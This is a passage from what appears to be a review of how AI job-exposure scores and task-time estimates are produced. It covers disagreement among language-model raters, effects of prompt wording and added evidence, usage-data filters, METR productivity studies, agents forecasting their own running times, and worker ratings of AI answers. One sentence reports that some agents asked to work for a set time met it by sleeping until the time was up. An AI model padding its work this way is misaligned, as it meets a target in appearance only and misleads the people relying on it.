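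Human ratings are also less reliable than they may appear. The human annotators in the 2023 study mostly did not know which occupations they were labelling, the Polish workers rarely did the tasks they rated, and the experts consulted by the OECD and for WORKBank often disagreed. The 2025 review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* adds that workers may overestimate or underestimate what AI can do because they fear for their jobs or are unfamiliar with AI.

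The choice of rater may not matter much for broad comparisons. In the 2023 study, both the human and the GPT-4 ratings show that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, and both relate in similar ways to earlier measures of automation. Newer model ratings can also rank tasks in much the same order as human ratings do. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compared its scores with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings on 98 tasks and found a Pearson correlation of 0.75 and a Spearman correlation of 0.82.

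Those results support using a model to put tasks or occupations in a rough order, but not to count exposed workers, because such counts depend on the level of the scores and the threshold chosen. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) recalculates the number of US workers whose occupations score above 0.5 on GPT-4's 2023 labels. The number is 5.5 million if only direct exposure counts and 74.1 million if tasks that need additional software count in full. GPT-4 gave these software-dependent tasks higher exposure ratings than the human raters did.

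Another objection is that the labels come from one model's general associations, with no evidence about the task and no reasoning that anyone can inspect. Mouchel and colleagues had seven open models rate the tasks again, with news reports, research abstracts and information about working conditions in the prompt, and weighted the models by how well their scores fitted actual use of Anthropic's Claude. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and that for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. These changes do not prove that GPT-4 was wrong in 2023, because the rubric, the models and the evidence all changed at once. But models can disagree even with a shared rubric, and *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports an earlier comparison in which three models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels.

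GPT-4's labels do not predict actual use very well either. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed in some way and tested whether its scores predicted which ones people use Claude for. The AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing (0.5), while the newer ratings reached 0.64 to 0.67. Use is an imperfect test of capability, because people may do a task with another product or not have tried AI for it yet. But the result suggests that GPT-4's distinction between direct and software-dependent exposure has little value for describing work with current systems, many of which can browse the web and use office software.

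Researchers nevertheless continue to use the 2023 labels, and often only the model's. Eloundou and colleagues presented the human ratings as their primary results, but *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, uses the GPT-4 ratings as its main measure and leaves the human ratings out of its comparisons.

The labels also affect data that could otherwise be used to check them. Mouchel and colleagues explain that Anthropic's measure of how much people use Claude for each task includes a filter based on the 2023 scores. The measure records no use of Claude for any task that scored below 0.5, even if many people use Claude for it. Comparing GPT-4's ratings with this measure therefore cannot reveal tasks that GPT-4 wrongly dismissed.

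## How ratings change with the model and the wording

In 2023, GPT-4's average exposure score differed from the human raters' by 0.01 to 0.09, depending on how much credit E2 tasks received. Switching models can change the average far more. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the 2023 rubric to the same tasks with three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and their mean exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The 2023 human averages fall within that range, at 0.15 to 0.47 depending on the treatment of E2. A study could therefore conclude that models underrate or overrate AI relative to the human raters, depending on which of these models it used.

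Ratings of individual occupations also vary by model. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the study, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, and another rated 51% that way. County-level estimates of AI's effect on the labour market were significantly negative under one model and positive but insignificant under another.

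### Nine models rate British jobs

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, looked at which changes in the rating process matter most. They used nine models: five versions of OpenAI's GPT, three of Google's Gemini Pro, and GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The tasks came from the British Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers say how important each of 44 general activities, such as writing long documents or lifting heavy objects, is in their job. Since "selling" or "solving problems" means different things in different jobs, the models rated every activity separately for 25 groups of occupations, for a total of 1,100 combinations.

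For each combination, a model gave a probability for each label from E0 to E3, using a time saving of 25% instead of 50% as the threshold. The researchers counted E1 in full and E2 and E3 at half, then averaged across each worker's activities, weighting each activity by its importance.

Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. But the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, even though the models' average scores ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46. Most jobs score somewhat below 0.5, so a modest increase in all the scores moves many of them above it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, close to that of Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores, about 2% of jobs would score above 0.5 with an average of 0.29, and about 34% would with an average of 0.46.

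Newer models sometimes give higher scores and sometimes lower ones. The average for Google's models fell from 0.40 to 0.29 over three generations, while the average for OpenAI's rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35.

Henseke and colleagues compared sources of variation by changing one at a time and measuring how well a single rating reproduced the order of the 1,100 combinations. A value of 1 means the order is perfectly stable. The value does not fall if one set of ratings is higher than another by a constant amount.

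| What changed between ratings | Reliability of the order |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 |
| Nothing but chance (GPT-4o) | 0.891 |
| Prompt wording (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

Running the same model several times makes its ratings look more stable than they are. Switching from one Gemini model to another changed the order of the ratings about as much as switching to another company's model. The changes to the prompt were small, such as simpler phrasing or fewer worked examples.

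Larger changes to the question had larger effects. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used the original 2023 rubric, which asks for a single label per task, its answers had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with its own answers to the main prompt, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. Part of the drop occurs because a scale with only three values produces many ties. The single-label format may also help explain why the rankings from the models tested by Yin and colleagues "barely correlate with each other", as quoted from the Northwestern University article.

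Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% of the time left the order of the jobs nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4%.

### What averaging several models can remove

An obvious remedy is to ask many models and take the average. Henseke and colleagues describe what this can achieve by splitting each rating into four parts:

$$G_c(r) = G_c^* + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

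Here $G_c(r)$ is the score that model $r$ gives to combination $c$, and $G_c^*$ is the true exposure. The term $b_c$ is an error that every model makes. The term $\delta_c(r)$ is a systematic deviation of one model, which it may share with others from the same company or generation. Whatever remains is $u_c(r)$, which covers a model's peculiar reading of one combination and the chance variation between runs. Averaging over $n$ models gives

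$$\bar{G}_c = G_c^* + b_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_r \delta_c(r) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_r u_c(r)$$

Averaging over more models shrinks the last two terms, since some models err upwards and others downwards, but it doesn't reduce the common error $b_c$, because all $n$ models share it. If the true exposure of summarising case files is 0.4 and every model overrates it by 0.2, the average settles at 0.6 however many models are included, and their close agreement makes 0.6 look reliable.

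In these data, three quarters of the variance in the ratings lies between combinations and one quarter comes from differences between models. Most of that quarter (72%) is idiosyncratic, which is the kind of error that averaging removes best. If one rating has a reliability of $R_1$, the average of $n$ has

$$R_n = \frac{nR_1}{1 + (n-1)R_1}$$

so nine models raise the reliability from 0.75 to 0.96. But the formula treats any bias common to all nine as a real difference between combinations.

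Such a bias could come from the text language models learn from, which includes research and commentary on which jobs AI will affect, so their ratings may partly repeat prevailing opinion. A comparison with human ratings offers mild evidence against a strong bias peculiar to language models. The new index correlates at 0.758 with the human version of the 2023 ratings and at 0.753 with GPT-4's version. If the nine models had such a bias, they would probably match GPT-4 more closely than they match people. However, this comparison would not reveal a belief that the human raters shared with the models.

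Averaging the models' ratings does not establish how high the ratings should be either, because the average depends on which models the researchers included. Henseke and colleagues therefore use only how the models rank jobs, and repeat every analysis with each model's ratings. With all nine models' ratings, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to other pay after 2022, though the decline had begun before ChatGPT. The results for job adverts varied by model. After the researchers allowed for differences in how easily people can work from home, adverts rose significantly in more exposed occupations according to seven models' ratings and fell slightly according to the other two.

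### Would a more concrete question help?

The three models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* agreed with each other much more closely than those tested by Yin and colleagues. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 rated how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and receives rewards for good results. The correlations between the models' scores ranged from 0.868 to 0.898 for tasks and from 0.965 to 0.971 for whole occupations.

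The question is more concrete than whether AI could halve the time a task takes. A model first decides whether the task requires a physical body, and if it does, the score is zero. Otherwise, the model rates eight properties from 1 to 10, such as whether a program could check the result and how many decisions depend on earlier ones, and the researchers average the scores. Pairs of models agreed on the first step, the most concrete one, for 94% to 95% of tasks.

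The high correlations also owe a good deal to that first step. Gemini gave zero to 43.9% of tasks and an average of 52.0 to the rest, with a standard deviation of 28.9 over all tasks. The share of the variance that comes from the division into physical and digital tasks is therefore

$$\frac{0.439 \times 0.561 \times 52.0^2}{28.9^2} \approx 0.80$$

If two models with such scores agreed on which tasks are physical, but their ratings of all other tasks were unrelated, their scores would still have a correlation of about 0.8. The models actually disagreed slightly over physical tasks, which would lower the figure to just under 0.75. The observed correlations are higher, so the models must also have agreed somewhat about digital work.

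Across occupations, the new index correlates with the 2023 human ratings at 0.854, but the correlation is −0.102 when only digital tasks count. The high correlation mostly reflects agreement that AI cannot do physical work. The low one does not indicate an error, because the two indices measure different things.

The more concrete rubric probably explains part of the better agreement. Averaging eight scores also cancels some noise, and a percentage of identical labels is a stricter test than a correlation. The two questions also went to different models. Separating these explanations would require asking the same models both questions about the same digital tasks. Even with the concrete rubric, the models' average scores still differed, with GLM-5.3 giving digital tasks an average of 59.6 and the other two about 52.

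### What added evidence changed

Another possible remedy is to give the models evidence to base their ratings on, as Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argued in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026). Their later study, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much difference this makes by having its seven open models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs twice, once with added context and once without.

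Besides the news and research passages and the information about working conditions, the context included a rule for choosing the label. The models had to split the task into two to five subtasks and base the label on the one that took most of the worker's time.

Mouchel and colleagues then combined the seven ratings, once with equal weights and once with weights calibrated to fit recorded use of Claude. In the table, the AUROC for use measures how well the scores rank tasks with recorded use above tasks without it. The last column shows how well the scores separate digital from physical tasks.

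| Ratings | Average task score | US workers in occupations above 0.5 | AUROC, Claude use | AUROC, digital or physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.348 | 36.2 million | 0.766 | 0.815 |
| No context, equal weights | 0.465 | 69.0 million | 0.813 | 0.915 |
| No context, calibrated | 0.377 | 49.9 million | 0.821 | 0.914 |
| Context, equal weights | 0.311 | 39.0 million | 0.797 | 0.885 |
| Context, calibrated | 0.257 | 30.1 million | 0.791 | 0.866 |

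With equal weights, context cut the number of exposed workers by 30 million, yet both measures of ranking fell slightly. The likely reason is the rule about subtasks. Many tasks combine some drafting, which AI can speed up, with a larger part that it can't, such as presenting a case to a jury. A model that follows the rule gives such a task no credit, when it might otherwise have given partial credit. This lowers many scores in the middle of the scale but does little to help the models identify which tasks belong at the top. The experiment added all three parts of the context together, so it cannot show which part lowered the scores.

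Context improved only the Pearson correlation between occupations' scores and their recorded use of Claude, which rose by 0.05 to 0.06. The rank correlation stayed at about 0.7. The occupations kept much the same order, but the differences between their scores matched the differences in usage more closely.

Calibration lowered the scores because about 92% of the tasks had no recorded use, which has little to do with accuracy. The weights that fit best were therefore those that brought the scores closest to zero. The procedure gave half the total weight to Qwen3, the model with the lowest average, and none to two others. Even Qwen3's average of 0.205 was three times the usage measure's average of 0.067, so no mixture of the seven models could have had an average that low.

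### Credit for software that does not yet exist

The new ratings differ most from GPT-4's in the share of tasks that AI could speed up only with further software or the ability to process images. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in this class in 2023, whereas the seven models with context put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven labelled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had.

Some of this comes from the wording of the rubric. The 2026 version describes an agent that can browse the web and use office programs, so summarising a long case file that the paralegal provides now counts as direct exposure. A tool that searches the law firm's own archive still counts as additional software.

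The remaining tasks have a weight, $\delta$, of 0 in the measure α, 0.5 in β and 1 in ζ. The next table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5 under other weights.

| $\delta$ | GPT-4, 2023 | Context, equal weights | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
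| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new versions produce a higher count of exposed workers than GPT-4's labels when the weight $\delta$ is low, and a lower count when it is high. Whether the 2023 ratings were too high or too low overall therefore depends on the choice of $\delta$.

Henseke and colleagues tried to estimate the weight from data by testing how strongly direct and software-dependent exposure each predicted whether British workers reported using AI, then taking the ratio of the two effects. The implied weight was 0.34 for Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings and ranged from slightly below zero to about 2 across the nine models. Replacing 0.5 with the implied weight changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01.

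Even a precise estimate would only have shown which weight best predicts the use of AI at one time. The weight expresses how much software that could be built, but hasn't been, should count. An agency planning next year's training courses may want to ignore such software, while one planning school curricula may want to count it in full. Data can show how quickly companies build it, but the agency still has to decide which period it cares about.

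### Usage data as a check

Records of what people use AI for seem to offer an escape from all this, since they do not depend on anyone's opinion of what AI can do. The measure against which Mouchel and colleagues tested their ratings falls short of that. Anthropic calculates it for each task $i$ as

$$\text{use}_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{observations}_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times a_i$$

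Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The factor $a_i$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and is higher when people hand the work over to Claude than when they do it with Claude. The $\beta_i$ in the second bracket is GPT-4's 2023 score. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), about 44% of tasks fall below that cut-off.

The filter favours the 2023 labels, because the measure counts it as a mistake when a newer model finds exposure in a task that GPT-4 labelled E0. The new ratings still ranked tasks better overall, although part of their advantage came from having a finer scale. When Mouchel and colleagues rounded the scores to three values, the difference over all tasks disappeared, but a smaller advantage remained among the tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* rejects a similar hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption,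 because the score includes theoretical exposure.

Even without the filter, recorded use would not prove that a task is exposed, because people also use AI when it cuts the time a task takes by less than half. The calibrated ratings put 24% of the tasks with recorded use in the lowest class. One of these tasks is critical care nurses' documentation of patients' histories, where AI may well help with the writing.

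Henseke and colleagues used simpler data from Anthropic, the share of all Claude conversations that falls into each of 630 topics. They had a model match the topics to their 44 activities. Activities that the nine models rated as more exposed also had more conversations, and the strength of this relationship hardly depended on which model did the rating. The relationship was weaker, but still present, when the researchers matched the topics without a generative model. Later models may have learned from text about how people use AI, which would make their ratings less independent of the usage data. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ratings shifted towards tasks that people were already bringing to Claude, but the other five comparisons between generations showed no significant shift.

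Usage data are much less informative about how high the ratings should be. The nine models' rankings predicted about equally well which British workers reported using AI, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.73, even though the share of jobs the models rated above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it cannot show which share is closest to the truth. To find out, someone would have to measure how much time workers save when they do the tasks with AI.

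## Model and human estimates of how long a task takes

To calculate how much time AI saves on a task, one needs to know how long the task takes with AI, $T_{\text{AI}}$, and how long it would have taken without, $T$. The saving is

$$s = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{AI}}}{T}$$

For any piece of work, researchers can measure how long it takes with AI or without it, but not both. A paralegal who has summarised a case file with AI can't then summarise it for the first time without AI. The other duration has to be estimated, and researchers increasingly ask a language model to do it.

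Hours of human work are a common measure of task difficulty. They let one compare tasks as different as writing a legal summary and fixing a software bug. Liu, Gala and colleagues argue in *BRIDGE* (2026) that they are also easier to interpret than benchmark scores.

### Estimates from a description or a transcript

The simplest method is to show a model a description of the task and ask how long an expert would need. Liu and colleagues also gave the model background, such as the name of the software project, and reference points for short and long tasks, then asked for a single number of minutes and a justification. If the work has already been done with AI, the model can instead use the transcript, which shows what the task involved.

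In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, a report for Anthropic, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude read transcripts of 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took the user with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would take 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cuts that by about 80%. In the most extreme case, teachers developed a curriculum in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours. The transcripts leave out work users do after the chat, such as checking facts or rewriting the draft, so the true savings are probably smaller.

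Tamkin and McCrory tested the estimates in two ways. They first varied the wording of the question, for example by replacing "employee with appropriate skills" with "skilled professional". The logarithms of the estimated times correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 across wordings. Using logarithms means that mistaking ten minutes for twenty counts as much as mistaking five hours for ten. This test shows that the estimates are stable, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate.

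The second test compared estimates with tracked time on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. The tasks came from JIRA, a program teams use to manage their work, and the developers had estimated each task themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the title and description of each task.

| Source of the estimate | Spearman correlation with tracked time | Pearson correlation of the logarithms |
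|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tasks with their true times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude's estimates rank the tasks almost as well as the developers' do, which supports Tamkin and McCrory's conclusion that Claude's are only slightly worse. The difference is larger for the correlations in the last column. When squared, they show that the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation and Claude's for 21%. Ranks ignore how far apart two tasks are, so the developers were probably much better at recognising the unusually short and long ones.

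The developers had the advantage of knowing the code and how long similar tickets had taken. They may also have influenced the result, because someone who has promised to finish in two hours may stop at about two hours, or record about that time. The test covers only software, so it is not direct evidence of how well Claude estimates the time a legal summary takes.

### How compression distorts estimated savings

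Claude's estimates varied much less than the tracked times. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and on the whole it overestimated more often. One can describe this compression with a straight line through the logarithms:

$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T$$

Here $\hat{T}$ is the estimate and $T$ is the true time. If $\beta$ is 1, the estimates grow in proportion to the true times, and if $\beta$ is 0, they don't vary with the true times.

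Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5 and that the estimates are correct for one-hour tasks. The estimate in hours is then the square root of the true time in hours. Suppose also that AI halves the time that three law-office tasks take, and that a clock measures the time with AI.

| Task | True time without AI | Time with AI | Estimated time without AI | True saving | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
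| Short letter | 15 min | 7.5 min | 30 min | 50% | 75% |
| Memo | 1 hour | 30 min | 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| Case summary | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 50% | 0% |

All three tasks just meet the usual threshold for exposure, but the estimates suggest that AI is most useful for letters and useless for case summaries.

The distortion is different if the model estimates both durations, as Claude did for Tamkin and McCrory. If it compresses both in the same way, $\alpha$ cancels and

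$$\frac{\hat{T}_{\text{AI}}}{\hat{T}} = \left(\frac{T_{\text{AI}}}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, a true time saving of 50% would appear as 29%, whatever the length of the task. The software tickets tested only Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI, so they cannot show how compression affected the reported 80% saving.

Compressed estimates can be consistent with good judgment, because the safest guess is close to the average when a ticket's title reveals little. If a forecaster minimizes squared error in the logarithms and reaches a correlation of $r$ with the truth, $\beta$ equals $r^2$, which is about 0.21 for a correlation of 0.46. Stretching such estimates to restore the spread would make the individual guesses worse. But compressed estimates understate how much tasks differ. Claude's estimates average 1.8 hours for legal tasks and about half an hour for food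 preparation, and Tamkin and McCrory note that the real difference may be larger.

### METR's study of its own staff

In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a similar method on 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run software. GPT-4o condensed each transcript but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then identified the requests that had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to complete them. Failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up the AI counted as zero.

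METR measured the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. An engineer who types one instruction and leaves Claude Code to work for an hour therefore adds only ten minutes to the total.

By this measure, the seven people completed the tasks between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain in productivity, for several reasons:

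- People use AI for jobs they would otherwise skip. One employee reviewed eight pieces of finished work and judged that 3.5 of them, with 47% of the estimated time, would not have happened without AI.
- Staff use Claude Code where they expect it to help. Someone who works four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four in meetings gets through 20 hours' work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.
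- Specialists do their usual work faster than the generic engineer whom GPT-5 had in mind.

The person with the highest figure averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others rarely ran more than one. Running agents in parallel may well raise output, but the extra tasks may be less valuable.

METR compared GPT-5's estimates with only 34 human estimates. GPT-5's were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and mostly longer. The correlation of the logarithms was 0.83, higher than the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test. But Anthropic compared estimates with tracked time, whereas METR compared them with other estimates, most of which staff had made about their own transcripts. If people and GPT-5 had the same misconceptions about how long work takes without AI, their estimates would still correlate strongly.

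### How well people judge the time AI saves

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR which suggests that people can badly misjudge how long a task takes. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

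Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off: economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers had recorded the working times themselves, so they had the data. But none of them did the same task both with and without AI, and the slowdown showed up only in the averages. METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the conclusion that AI slows developers down.

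A follow-up with newer tools supports that caution. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the second. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. The experiment therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helps most, and METR thinks the true savings are likely larger. Some developers also found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

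In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public results from two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

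Human estimates can still be useful. In Anthropic's test, developers' estimates of how long ordinary tickets would take were moderately accurate. People do much worse when they have to compare work they did with AI to how long it would have taken without it. A model has to make the same comparison when it estimates time saved from a transcript.

### Agents' estimates of their own running time

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. How long an agent takes is easier to check than how long a person would take, because one can run the agent and time it. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, from science questions to programming and research. They measured the actual times in separate runs of the same tasks with no time limit. Fable 5.1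 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error, in either direction | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Average overestimate | 1.3 times | about 3 times | 1.4 times |
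| $\beta$ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |

The agents mostly overestimated how long their tasks would take, whereas people tend to underestimate. $\beta$ is close to 1 for all three agents, so their forecasts were hardly compressed. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would therefore remove most of its bias, though errors on individual tasks would remain. The median forecast was the same for all three agents even though Sol needed less than half as long as Fable, which suggests that the forecasts depend more on the task than on the agent's speed.

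Earlier models did worse. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models from four families overestimated their own task times by a factor of four to seven. When the harder-sounding of two tasks was the quicker one, GPT-5 ordered the pair correctly only 18% of the time.

In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Both forecast roughly an hour and a half for almost everything, and $\beta$ was 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Opus's average forecast of 99 minutes was close to its average running time of 85, but only because its usual guess happened to be near the time it usually took. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. The later agents' tasks varied far more in length, which makes it easier to forecast times roughly in proportion to the actual ones, so better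 models may explain only part of the improvement.

More information about the task did not consistently make either model's time forecasts more accurate. Opus 5 and Sol made forecasts for the same kind of task from the prompt alone, with the documentation, and with a chance to try the program first. Sol predicted longer times as it received more information.

When asked how long a task would take "a skilled human professional" instead of "you", Fable 5 gave estimates about four times as long, and Sol about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%. For rebuilding the program LuaJIT, Fable 5 forecast eight hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. The models thus distinguish their own time from human time, at least for large projects. On short tasks, their estimates for themselves were no shorter than those for people.

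The agents' estimates were much better after the work was done, as long as they could see evidence of how much time had passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long it had taken on 23 finished tasks, and removed this evidence in stages. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Taking away all tools, or showing the model only a reconstructed transcript, changed little. But when timestamps and similar clues were also removed, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two agents' errors rose to about 2.6. Short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Excluding those questions, their error factors were 1.7 and 1.4.

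The agents therefore seem to work out the time from clues in the transcript, such as a message that a test finished in 2.34 seconds. In another preliminary study, counting the visible events in a transcript predicted the running time slightly better than asking the agent. The event count had a correlation of 0.91 with running time in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, compared with 0.86 and 0.48 for the agents' estimates.

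Access to a clock also explains how an agent can keep to a schedule without being good at forecasting. When asked to work for a set time, Astra typically missed it by a factor of only 1.18, although its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.9. In some of the runs that ended on time, the agent slept until the time was up.

### Success rates by task length

Time estimates are more useful when they can be related to a model's success rate. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR gives models a fixed set of tasks and gets the human times from people with relevant expertise.

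Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, drew a similar curve from real use in November 2025. They sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million requests that customers' software sent directly to Claude. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how long a person working alone would need and judged whether Claude had succeeded. They then averaged the time estimates and success judgments for each O\*NET task.

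For the direct requests, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, compared with METR's horizon of 2 hours for the same model. In conversations, where users can correct Claude along the way, the success rate fell more slowly, and Appel and colleagues extrapolated that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

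Users choose which tasks to bring to Claude, so these numbers do not measure what it can do with an arbitrary task. If users avoid tasks they expect it to fail, the success rate looks too high. A better model might not improve the curve, since users may respond by giving it harder work.

Compression could also shift the crossing point. Under the formula in the law-office example, an estimate of 3.5 hours would correspond to about 12 hours of real work. Claude's general tendency to overestimate would shift it in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured the net effect for these conversations.

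A further problem is that one model supplied both numbers from the same transcript. Let $u$ be the error in the estimated log length and $v$ the error in the success label $\hat{o}$. If these errors are unrelated to the true length and the true outcome $o$, the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, is

$$\text{Cov}(\log\hat{T}, \hat{o}) = \text{Cov}(\log T, o) + \text{Cov}(u, v)$$

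The last term would be zero if errors in estimating length and success were independent, but they may not be when one model makes both estimates. Claude may take repeated requests for corrections as a sign both that the task is long and that the attempt failed, which would make success appear to fall with length even if it didn't. A long, polished answer could have the opposite effect by making the task look big and the result look good. METR's benchmark supports the general finding that longer tasks fail more often, because its task times come from humans and not from the model under test. But it cannot confirm the slope of Anthropic's curve.

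Liu and colleagues avoid asking a model for its opinion of the length. They infer each task's difficulty $b$ from which models succeed at it, using

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $a$ shows how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. On METR's tasks, $b$ rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time ($R^2 = 0.81$), and each additional unit of difficulty means about 2.26 times as many hours. This lets them predict human times for new tasks from success rates alone. But one couldn't use those times to test whether models fail more often on longer tasks, because the method assigns more hours to the tasks that models fail.

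Anthropic's labels also affect its economic forecasts. Tamkin and McCrory calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth. Appel and colleagues multiplied the time savings by the success rates, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points based on conversations and 1.0 based on direct requests. Anthropic (2026) applied the same framework to its February 2026 data. For Claude.ai, the check on the success labels compared them with a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts. Claude's answers to a simple question matched those ratings better than its answers to a detailed one.

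## Model graders and workers judging finished work

Anthropic's success rates for real use rely on Claude's judgments of conversations in which Claude did the work. Mertens and colleagues instead surveyed workers, who gave 60,845 ratings of AI-written answers to assignments from occupations in which they had experience. Lyu and Thompson later had models grade thousands of these answers, so we can compare the models' ratings with the workers'.

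### From task statement to rated answer

GPT-5 wrote six assignments for each of the 11,768 O\*NET tasks that had passed GPT-4's screening for time savings. It then checked that each assignment was self-contained, required only text and covered a meaningful part of the task. It rewrote assignments that failed up to ten times, and the researchers dropped 232 tasks that still had too few valid ones.

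Turning a task into text can change the task. Mertens and colleagues give the example of an O\*NET task, helping students with coursework outside class. The assignment describes a student with an unfinished literary analysis and asks how the tutor would run a 30-minute video call. A good plan earns a high score, but it doesn't show that an AI system could run the call.

Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote the answers, all with the same prompt and a 700-word limit. Each worker picked a task from a list for their occupation and rated five models' answers to one assignment. The results published in July 2026 cover 12,078 assignments from 6,648 tasks.

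Workers gave 60.0% of the answers at least a 7, which means the work is usable without edits. A 6 means the answer needs only minor edits, so an answer can count as a failure because of a small correction. Workers gave 49.7% of the answers at least an 8, the level of an average worker, and 27.0% a 9.

Success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. If $p$ is the share of answers that score 7 or higher and $T$ is the worker's estimate of how many minutes the task takes a person, the fitted curve is

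$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27 \log_{10} T$$

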